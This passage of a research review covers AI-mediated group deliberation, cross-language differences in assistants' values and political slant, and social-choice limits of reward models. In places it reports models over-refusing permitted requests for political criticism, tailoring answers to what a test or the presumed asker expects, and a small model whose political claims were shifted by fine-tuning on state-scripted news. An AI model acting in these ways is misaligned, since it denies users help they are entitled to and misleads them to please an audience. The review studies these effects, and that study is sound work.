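About three-quarters of the rounds in the main samples began with some disagreement. To see whose views shaped the statements, Tessler and colleagues used a language tool that places each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. They treated each group statement's position as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's positions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revisions. The weight apparently rose because people in the minority objected to the first statement and the system responded to their objections.

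Participants' own opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, even though the statements gave the minority extra space. The majority side gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent.

An average weight also guarantees nothing to any particular minority. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, criticize the Schulze method for always following a majority, however slim its lead and however strongly the others object. Suppose three people score one statement 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4 and 7. The first wins by two votes to one, although its two supporters barely prefer it and the third person strongly opposes it.

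They describe a worse case, in which a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. This happens because the protection against vote-splitting makes the 99 similar statements count as one.

Chooi and colleagues propose choosing only from what economists call the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives:

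share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the group

The Habermas Machine drafts 16 statements for each one that it shows a group. In a group of five, one person is 20 per cent of the group and can block a statement if they prefer more than 80 per cent of the 16, or at least 13, to it. Each member can therefore rule out their three least favourite statements. Two people can block a statement if they both prefer the same ten or more statements to it. At least one statement always survives, because if each of the five members in turn strikes out the three remaining statements they like least, they remove 15, and the last one is in the core.

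The guarantee depends on which drafts are on the list. If all 16 ignore a minority's main concern, striking out three will not produce a statement that addresses it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing varied drafts beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They also warn that the reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would distort the simulated election even under a fair voting rule.

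Chooi and colleagues tested their proposal only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. In those tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far outside the core, while statements that a model wrote to express common ground were usually close to it. The theoretical weakness is real, but nobody has yet shown how often it harms actual minorities.

### Acceptable wording or shared reasoning

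High ratings for a statement could mean that people worked through their disagreement, or that the model wrote something nobody objected to. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the Habermas Machine's results cannot show which happened, because participants ranked statements and did not deliberate directly with one another.

In the control experiment, people who read one another's opinions did not converge, so the group statements must have contributed to the convergence seen with the Habermas Machine. But a merely persuasive text would produce the same result. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the side that their statements favoured and found no significant relationship. This is evidence against simple persuasion, although a test on about 125 rounds could miss a modest effect.

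Flechtner recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used to study citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as "slower traffic is safer", and rank a list of policies. The index measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also think alike about the policies:

index = 1 − 2 × average over all pairs of |correlation on considerations − correlation on policies|

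If two people's answers correlate at −0.4 on both the considerations and the policies, the index is 1, because their disagreement about what to do follows from their reasons. If their answers correlate at −0.4 on the considerations but 0.6 on the policies, the index is −1, because they have reached similar conclusions without similar reasoning.

An evaluation of this kind would show whether AI mediation changes how people reason, which approval ratings cannot show. It is less clear whether a low score should count against a consensus. For example, one resident might support a lower speed limit because of pollution and another because of children's safety. This pair would score lower on the index, but their agreement is genuine and would be enough to change the speed limit.

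Flechtner also argues that language models are poor at ranking statements by several people's values. This criticism applies less to the Habermas Machine, which used a reward model trained for the task and then asked people to vote. The researchers found that it outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, but the comparison dates from 2024 and may not hold for newer models.

### What a consensus statement is for

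*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several other critics, who question the aim itself. Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, so naming a system built to maximise agreement after him misreads his philosophy. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such technology treats political conflict as a technical problem.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues against the idea that a group has a single will that a better method could reveal. Every method, from opinion polls to language models, relies on choices about what counts as representative. In the example with three scores, choosing by the mean gives A and choosing by the minimum gives B, and the three people's opinions alone cannot settle which one expresses the group's view. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI-written statements can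 serve as compasses that help people reflect on their own views and those of others, but should never be used to make binding decisions.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues largely accept this. They say that the system's statements are proposals for people to criticise, change or reject. They also define common ground more loosely than their critics do, as claims that people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could even report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would set the agenda for a later debate.

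The remaining dispute is mostly about how people use these statements. Bakker and colleagues had already warned that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous when it was not. In nearly 60 per cent of their divisive rounds, neither of the system's statements satisfied everyone, so an official who read only the winning text could easily miss that someone disagreed.

Zaghouani suggests ways to make this harder. Every statement would include a line naming unresolved conflicts, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. To check whether a participant's contribution produced a clause, the system would generate the statement again without that person's text and compare the two versions. Bakker and colleagues ran a similar exclusion test, but this one would examine single clauses and show participants the result. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

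Traceable clauses and a better voting rule would not supply what people get from meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues agree that their format gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, although its privacy may encourage frankness. AI facilitation may also keep some people away. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey did not show them any AI-written statements, so it measured their reluctance before they had any experience of the format.

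#### Larger groups

Newer models can read thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that everyone in a large group accepts may have very little content. Tessler and colleagues raise this risk and suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Residents could inspect the result at every level. But a view that one person in ten holds could be a minority at every table and disappear in the first step.

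Some evidence suggests a trade-off between agreement and substance. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement in ten deliberations. No method produced statements that were both the most representative of participants' views and the most useful to a policymaker. Other language models judged both qualities, so the finding needs checking with people.

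### Simulated group discussions

Low and colleagues had AI agents deliberate in people's place. On their public platform, Habermolt, an agent interviews its user and can then join discussions in the user's absence, writing an opinion and ranking statements. Users can correct what it wrote. The average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 (1 means identical) when agents wrote from their general memory of a user, and 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison suggests that agents fill gaps in their information about a user with their model's usual answer, though it includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews.

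If agents write similar opinions, a simulated group might agree far more easily than the people it represents. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested this against records of 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle, in which people must decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's initial answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

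Only 24 per cent of the human groups ended with identical answers, but this figure is misleading because about a fifth of participants never posted, and their earlier answers stayed on record. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, 51.1 per cent reached full agreement. The matching agent groups did so in 85.2 per cent of cases, or 95.6 per cent when the model reasoned at length before answering.

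When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, the reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7 per cent of groups, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. On the original puzzle, 91 per cent of the reasoning groups agreed even without discussion, when the agents could not see one another's messages.

This puzzle has a correct answer, so the results do not apply directly to subjective questions. Shao also ran a small test in which 20 people in five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The error reversed, and agents gave up their assigned opinions less readily than people did. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that simulated groups always agree too much.

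Flechtner's larger study suggests that on policy questions, simulated groups agree too much mainly because the agents start out too alike. It covers 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, and two-thirds of the runs included a discussion. Before any discussion, the average distance between members' questionnaire answers was about 6.5 for the agents and 18.8 for people. Discussion brought people slightly closer together, to 17.6, while the agents moved slightly apart. The agents still ended up far more alike than the people, so counting opinions at the end of such a simulation would overstate agreement, even though the discussion did not cause it.

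Agents given different value profiles still didn't match people, but they differed from them in a new way. In a smaller trial with 60 discussions, Flechtner wrote the profiles from clusters of real participants' answers and assigned one to each agent. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. Discussion then brought the agents closer on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas people had moved closer on both, and more on the policies.

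## What deployed assistants do with contested questions

People ask an assistant whether to accept a job, how to handle a quarrel with a friend, or what to think of a government, and it replies in paragraphs. They rarely give it a questionnaire, so to study ordinary use, researchers either analyse real conversations or write realistic requests and compare the replies.

### Values in 300,000 conversations

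In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of conversations with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They counted as a value any normative consideration that a reply stated or demonstrated, and found 3,307 values.

That is too many to compare one by one, so Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) merged values with similar meanings, which left 339. The researchers then sampled 309,815 conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task. They sampled equally across three versions of Claude and the 20 languages people use most on its website, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, and also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

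Some values tend to appear together. Replies marked as warm, for example, are often also encouraging, and less often rigorous. The researchers used these patterns to place every conversation on four axes, much as Inglehart and Welzel reduced survey questions to a map with two axes. The study adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's expressed values. The table gives the models' average positions where the study's text states them, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

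| Axis | Models | Languages at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Sonnet 4.6: 0.14 towards deference; Opus 4.6: 0.09 towards deference; Opus 4.7: 0.24 towards caution | Arabic most deferential, English most cautious |
| Warmth or rigour | Sonnet 4.6: 0.17 towards warmth; Opus 4.6: 0.10 towards rigour | Hindi and Arabic warmest, English and Russian most rigorous |
| Depth or brevity | Opus 4.7: 0.23 towards depth; Sonnet 4.6: 0.14 towards brevity; Opus 4.6: 0.08 towards brevity | English towards depth, Arabic towards brevity |
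| Candour or execution | Opus 4.7 towards candour, Opus 4.6 towards execution | Dutch towards candour, Indonesian towards execution |

Opus 4.7 more often warned users about risks they hadn't mentioned and criticised their work, while Sonnet 4.6 more often joked, offered comfort and praised users' ideas. But the differences between models are small. The largest, between these two models on the axis from deference to caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions on that axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time. Differences between the three models account for only about 3 per cent of the variance on this axis, less than differences between countries account for on most survey topics.

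Across languages, Claude's responses differed most in warmth and candour. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic does not know the cause. Claude may have learned its intended character less thoroughly in languages with less training text, or it may be following each language's norms of politeness.

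It is also hard to be sure that language itself causes the difference. People who write to Claude in Hindi may have different jobs and habits from those who write in English, and may ask about different things. The adjustments account for these differences only as far as the labels capture them. Two conversations might both be labeled career advice even if one comes from a nervous student and the other from a manager who wants a blunt opinion.

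The labels may also introduce error, because Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, Hindi replies will look warmer than they are. Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. The four axes also capture only about 15 per cent of the variation left after the adjustments, so models or languages could differ in ways the axes miss.

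Anthropic is studying its own product, and it treats the fact that the results match its staff's impressions of the models as a sign that the method works. The Decoder points out that this is not an independent check. Since February 2026, Anthropic has let a few outside groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, study their own questions using samples of real conversations, though Anthropic chose the groups and Claude reads the conversations for them.

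The study didn't survey users about their values, so it can't show whether Claude's warmer replies in Hindi are closer to what Hindi speakers value, or whether those users would prefer the rigour that Russian speakers get.

### Advice to people in different countries

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude's advice with survey data by rewriting 55 World Values Survey questions, mostly ones on which countries differ greatly, as requests for help. For example, the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out and who was being urged by the grandparents to tell him it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, with a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" placed before the request.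 A model then judged where the advice would fall on the survey's answer scale. A human coder who checked 40 of the replies gave very similar ratings.

The user's country made little difference to Claude's advice. In three-quarters of the 545 comparisons that had survey data, the position implied by the advice did not change. When it changed, it moved towards the country's average 60 per cent of the time. Claude usually presented several views but leaned towards one. It recommended one position outright in 30 per cent of replies, and in 80 per cent of those about gender and family. It left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5 per cent of replies.

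Pourdavood also asked Claude the original survey questions and reports that its answers to 31 of 47 fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. An individual person's answers can also fall outside that range. Claude always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02, but anyone who answers 10 is also above every national average. Claude answers like one person with firm views, with almost none of the disagreement found within a country. Pourdavood attributes those views largely to Anthropic's written principles, but did not test a version of Claude trained without them.

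### The same question in Chinese and English

Language has a clearer effect on answers to political questions. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of replies, translated into the same language, without knowing which was originally in Chinese. For 70 questions about China, they judged the Chinese reply more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

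The researchers then used a language model as the judge, which let them test more models. It judged the Chinese reply more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern. These percentages measure how often the Chinese reply was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese replies were always slightly more favourable would score 100 per cent.

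Waight and colleagues argue that the cause is training text. They searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for passages that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.6 per cent of all documents matched, and up to 24 per cent of those mentioning some political leaders and institutions did. They also gave a small open model, Llama 2 13B, further training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its Chinese replies about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect. When they asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model replied that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China was a democracy.

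The experiment shows that such text can shift a small model, but not how much it shifted GPT-4o or Claude, whose developers don't disclose their training data. The team also compared replies in English and the national language for 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of that language's speakers. In countries with a less free press, replies in the national language tended to favour the government more than replies in English did. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press may differ in other relevant ways, such as how much text exists in their languages.

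The effect has persisted in newer models. *Model Audit*, the team's online update, repeats the test on nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 59 per cent, because its English replies were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the government's phrase.

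### Whether the developer's country matters

*Cross-Model Audit*, from the same team, compares different models' replies in the same language, because comparing a model with itself in two languages cannot show whether it favours China in both. It turns the results into scores using the same kind of formula as a reward model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Its reply would be more favourable than the average model's in about 98 per cent of comparisons (odds of about 40 to 1).

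Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran a broader comparison in October 2026, described in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). The company asked models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. The results cover ten Chinese models, eleven American ones and four from other countries. Each model got a score from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most).

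The developer's country only partly predicted how a model answered questions about China. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "does china violate human rights?" with a yes and a list of abuses, while some models from elsewhere occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. Most models, both Chinese and American, were more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in English, Russian or Spanish. This gap was much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov also found that models generally became less favourable to China when told that a US company was using them. Some models may therefore use the language of a question as a clue to who is asking and what answer they expect.

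These scores depend on what counts as a lean. Vals AI counted a reply as pro-China if it agreed with an official position, which would include a position that is true. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, so its score depends on whether refusals count as neutral, as pro-China or not at all. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position. When models had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned more often about which response the test expected.

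The political slant of a response depends on the subject as well as the model. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) tested models with 36,000 requests to write about 60 political issues from American and Chinese news. On issues concerning China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the language of the request influenced the slant more than the developer's country did. On American governance and foreign policy, the developer's country was the better predictor.

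American models can also be reluctant to criticise foreign governments in English. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict it. Fortune (2026) notes that the Board sent the requests in English from Australia, so neither the language nor the user's location explains the difference.

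A refusal does not necessarily mean approval. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that permit criticism. They were more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive governments, but often because of the danger to the protester. The Oversight Board could not determine why the refusal rates differed.

### Changing with the language without matching its speakers

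Durmus and colleagues found that translating a question did not bring a model's answers closer to those of the people who speak the language. This is compatible with the large effects of language found here, because Waight and colleagues compared a model's reply in Chinese with its reply in English, while Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with people's. Wedgwood and colleagues measured both, and in three of their four models, switching languages changed the answers without bringing them closer to those of the country's people.

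If training text causes a model's answers to shift with the language of the question, there is little reason to expect those answers to match the opinions of that language's speakers. The text available in a language reflects who publishes in it and what they are allowed to print. Articles scripted by a government department, for example, are not a sample of their readers' opinions. Several of the models that Waight and colleagues tested also gave more favourable replies about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

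In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested whether such shifts follow cultural values. They asked 11 models to write about 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers then placed the neutral passages on a line between that model's own arguments for and against.

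Most of the variation in where neutral passages fell, 88 per cent, was between passages from the same model in the same language on the same topic, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. The language of the prompt accounted for 62 per cent of the remaining, systematic variation (about 7 per cent of the total), and the choice of model accounted for only 12 per cent of the systematic variation. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the differences between languages matched differences in cultural values no better than chance.

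If a model argues more fiercely against a policy in Greek than in English, the end of the line moves, and this measure will place a neutral passage with the same content differently in the two languages. All 11 models also received the same translations, so an oddly translated phrase could have shifted all their results in the same direction.

On some questions, a shift may still bring a model closer to a language's speakers. Chinese survey respondents report unusually high trust in their institutions, so a favourable reply in Chinese may resemble their answers more than the English reply does. This would fit the modest gain that Liu, Kaneko and Chu found when they asked in Chinese about values. Neither Waight and colleagues nor Vals AI compared the replies with what Chinese people think. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because people may not tell a survey what they believe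 about a government that punishes criticism.

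## Theory: what happens when differing preferences are combined into one score

An assistant's leanings come from the preference stage as well as from training text, because developers combine many people's choices into one score for each answer. When those people disagree, combining their choices amounts to holding a vote, and the training formula determines the voting rule.

### Which answer gets the highest score

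The reward models described earlier link scores to choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. With two answers, some gap will match almost any split among raters, but with three or more, the scores have to fit every pair at once, which may be impossible.

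Suppose a chatbot could answer the speed-limit question in three ways: keep the present limits (A), lower them near schools (B), or lower them everywhere (C). Sixty per cent of the raters rank these A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the limits | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: lower them near schools | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
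| C: lower them everywhere | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other options, but the reward model ranks B first. The best-fitting scores place B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C. With these scores, the model predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, but B actually does so 40 per cent of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this pattern is general. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. With hidden context, the learned ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

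*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the answer with the highest average win rate also gets the highest score. At the best fit, a small change to any one score brings no improvement, which is true only if the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, and therefore a higher real one.

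Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the pattern the theorem predicts in a simulation. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Commercial reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so they may follow the Borda count only loosely.

Putting B first is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. The reinforcement step can then magnify B's narrow lead. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, it would end up giving B about 21 times as often as A.

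The winner also depends on which other answers raters see. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. If the pool contains many answers of each kind, and two of the same kind count as a tie, B comes first only when more than a fifth of the pool resembles C, an answer that everyone ranks below B. Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, so the winner could depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives near-duplicates less weight, but it requires developers to decide which answers count as similar.

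Cleaning the data can also change the voting rule. Many developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals each beats by a majority, so A would win. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, obtain other voting rules by changing the training formula.

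Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters who understood the Borda count could exploit it. If the 60 per cent pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed some modest conditions for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets them all. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains the conditions, which apply to AI training to different degrees.

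| Arrow's condition | In training |
|---|---|
| The rule works for any combination of individual rankings | Applies, because developers cannot choose what raters think, although views on related answers tend to go together |
| The result is a complete ranking without contradictions | Applies to a reward model, because numbers always form an order, but not to the finished assistant, which only has to produce answers |
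| If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too | Desirable, and the Borda count meets it, but simple reward models can fail it |
| The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two | Standard training fails it, because the presence of C can reverse A and B |

Standard training of reward models avoids dictatorship by giving up the last of Arrow's conditions, so the theorem does not make reward models impossible. Conitzer and colleagues say that any acceptable rule for combining rankings has to weaken that condition.

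Training a reward model also differs from the elections in Arrow's theorem, where voters rank a fixed list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each rater compares a few answers from an endless supply, and the reward model must score answers that nobody has rated. They warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input cannot work, because which of the theorem's conditions matter depends on the decision.

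Reward models must score new answers, which creates a problem that elections do not have. A linear reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the only feature is how far the answer would lower speed limits, with values of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, use three such points to show that a linear score can rank them only in order or in reverse, so B can never come first. If every rater ranked them B, C, A, the best-fitting score would rise with the feature and place C above B, even though every rater preferred B.

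*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that linear rewards cannot reproduce the Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, it also proves that a large family of training formulas, including Bradley-Terry, can violate even unanimous preferences when the reward is linear. Nasipuri and colleagues report that a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy extends this result to more flexible formulas. Training respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons evenly cover the possible differences between answers, but it can still violate majority preferences.

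Nasipuri and colleagues allow a small correction to each answer's linear score and calculate the smallest total correction that restores unanimous and majority preferences. New answers have no correction, so a developer can score them using only the linear part. On one set of real preferences, a linear score trained with their method produced 16 per cent fewer violations than the usual one. Large reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, so these proofs show that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in practice.

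### Groups with opposed preferences

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that one reward model cannot represent groups whose preferences differ. Suppose 80 per cent of raters choose short answers 90 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent choose them 10 per cent of the time. A reward model that fits the pooled data predicts that raters choose short answers 74 per cent of the time, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 too high for the minority.

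Each group's error is the 80-point difference between the groups multiplied by the share of raters outside that group. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a similar result for the trained assistant. Each group loses at least a minimum amount of reward compared with what it would get from an assistant trained for that group alone, and this minimum rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

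A test of this used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Their alternative trains a separate reward model for each group, without knowing in advance who belongs to which. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats. The assistant then trains on whichever group currently has the lowest average reward:

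goal = make the lowest group average as high as possible, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model

For one pair of groups, this assistant's answers beat the starting model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons for one group and 60 per cent for the other. When an assistant was trained with a single reward and one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the figures were 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons, and the researchers set the number of groups at two.

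In a smaller experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A single reward produced long, positive reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones. But each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so the same reviews could fully satisfy both.

Opposed preferences are harder to combine. If two groups want opposite answers, and each values its own at 1 and the other at 0, the worst-off rule gives each answer half the time (ignoring the drift penalty), whether the minority is 40 per cent of the population or 1 per cent. The rule also assumes that a reward of 1 means the same for both groups. This assumption was also a difficulty for one of the welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues tested.

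### Cycles and strength of feeling

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

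They also prove that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that people rank answers partly at random, choosing each next answer with probability proportional to its appeal. Real opinions are often more orderly. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if the options lie on one scale, such as speed limits, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. Also, one cycle among thousands of answers does not make the whole ranking useless.

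Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. A model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the model predicts people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other assistant. In the three-way cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticises the Borda count with an example in which red wins even though three of five people like blue best.

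Liu, Long and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. But their theorem implies that, without a drift penalty, it keeps more than one answer only if no answer beats each of the others by a majority. In the speed-limit example, A beats each of the others, so Nash learning would always give A, even though 40 per cent of people rank it last.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose this information is worth minus 1 point to each of 80 richer students, who find it a nuisance, and 10 points to each of 20 poorer students. Including it has a net benefit of 120 points, yet 80 per cent of the students comparing the two answers prefer the one without it.

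They prove that no method can always use such choices to recover the ranking of answers by average benefit. Standard training does recover it if the hidden differences make people's valuations vary in the same way for every answer. The grant example does not meet this condition, because valuations vary much more for one answer than the other.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average benefit training can lose. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry formula based on those values. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 per cent of the time.

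If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the achievable benefit at this β. Nash learning comes close to this limit when β is large. Standard training can do about twice as badly, and far worse once the drift penalty applies. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they do not measure what users of any existing assistant lose.

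### One score and one model

Most of these results concern a score that depends only on the question and the answer. They do not rule out one model serving people who disagree, because a model can respond to context. A reward model given a student's income could score the grant information high for some students and low for others. An assistant could then learn to mention it whenever a student worries about fees. Bakker and colleagues' reward model already works this way, taking each participant's opinion as input.

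Context weakens another impossibility result. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to human feedback. Sen proved that no rule can work for all preferences, respect unanimity, and give two people the final say over one private matter each. If each person's private matter is how a chatbot talks to them, the model can often avoid the conflict by answering them differently.

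A single model can also vary its answers without knowing who is asking. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models that, with enough data, came close to the real spread of survey answers. But if users are split 60/40 over which answer they want, a model that matches that split satisfies fewer of them than one that always gives the majority's answer. Better scoring cannot satisfy two people who ask the same question in the same words but want opposite answers.

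Someone therefore has to choose how to weigh differing preferences, and Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make that choice openly. In one of their proposals, several raters rank the same answers, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model trains on them. In another, a model predicts individual ratings from raters' characteristics, and developers combine its predictions for a sample that represents everyone the system affects. Demographic details alone would be a poor basis for these predictions, given how little they helped Park and colleagues predict individual answers.

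The choice of rule would still be contentious. In a 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, three well-known rules each rank a different option first.

### Data that would reveal the differences

Distinguishing a population of undecided people from one split into two firm camps takes at least two choices per person. Suppose raters split 50/50 on each of two questions about speed limits. If they are all undecided, about half will choose the stricter limit on one question and the looser limit on the other. If they belong to two firm camps, each rater will choose the stricter limit both times or the looser limit both times.

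Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also work, and the time they take may indicate how strongly they feel.

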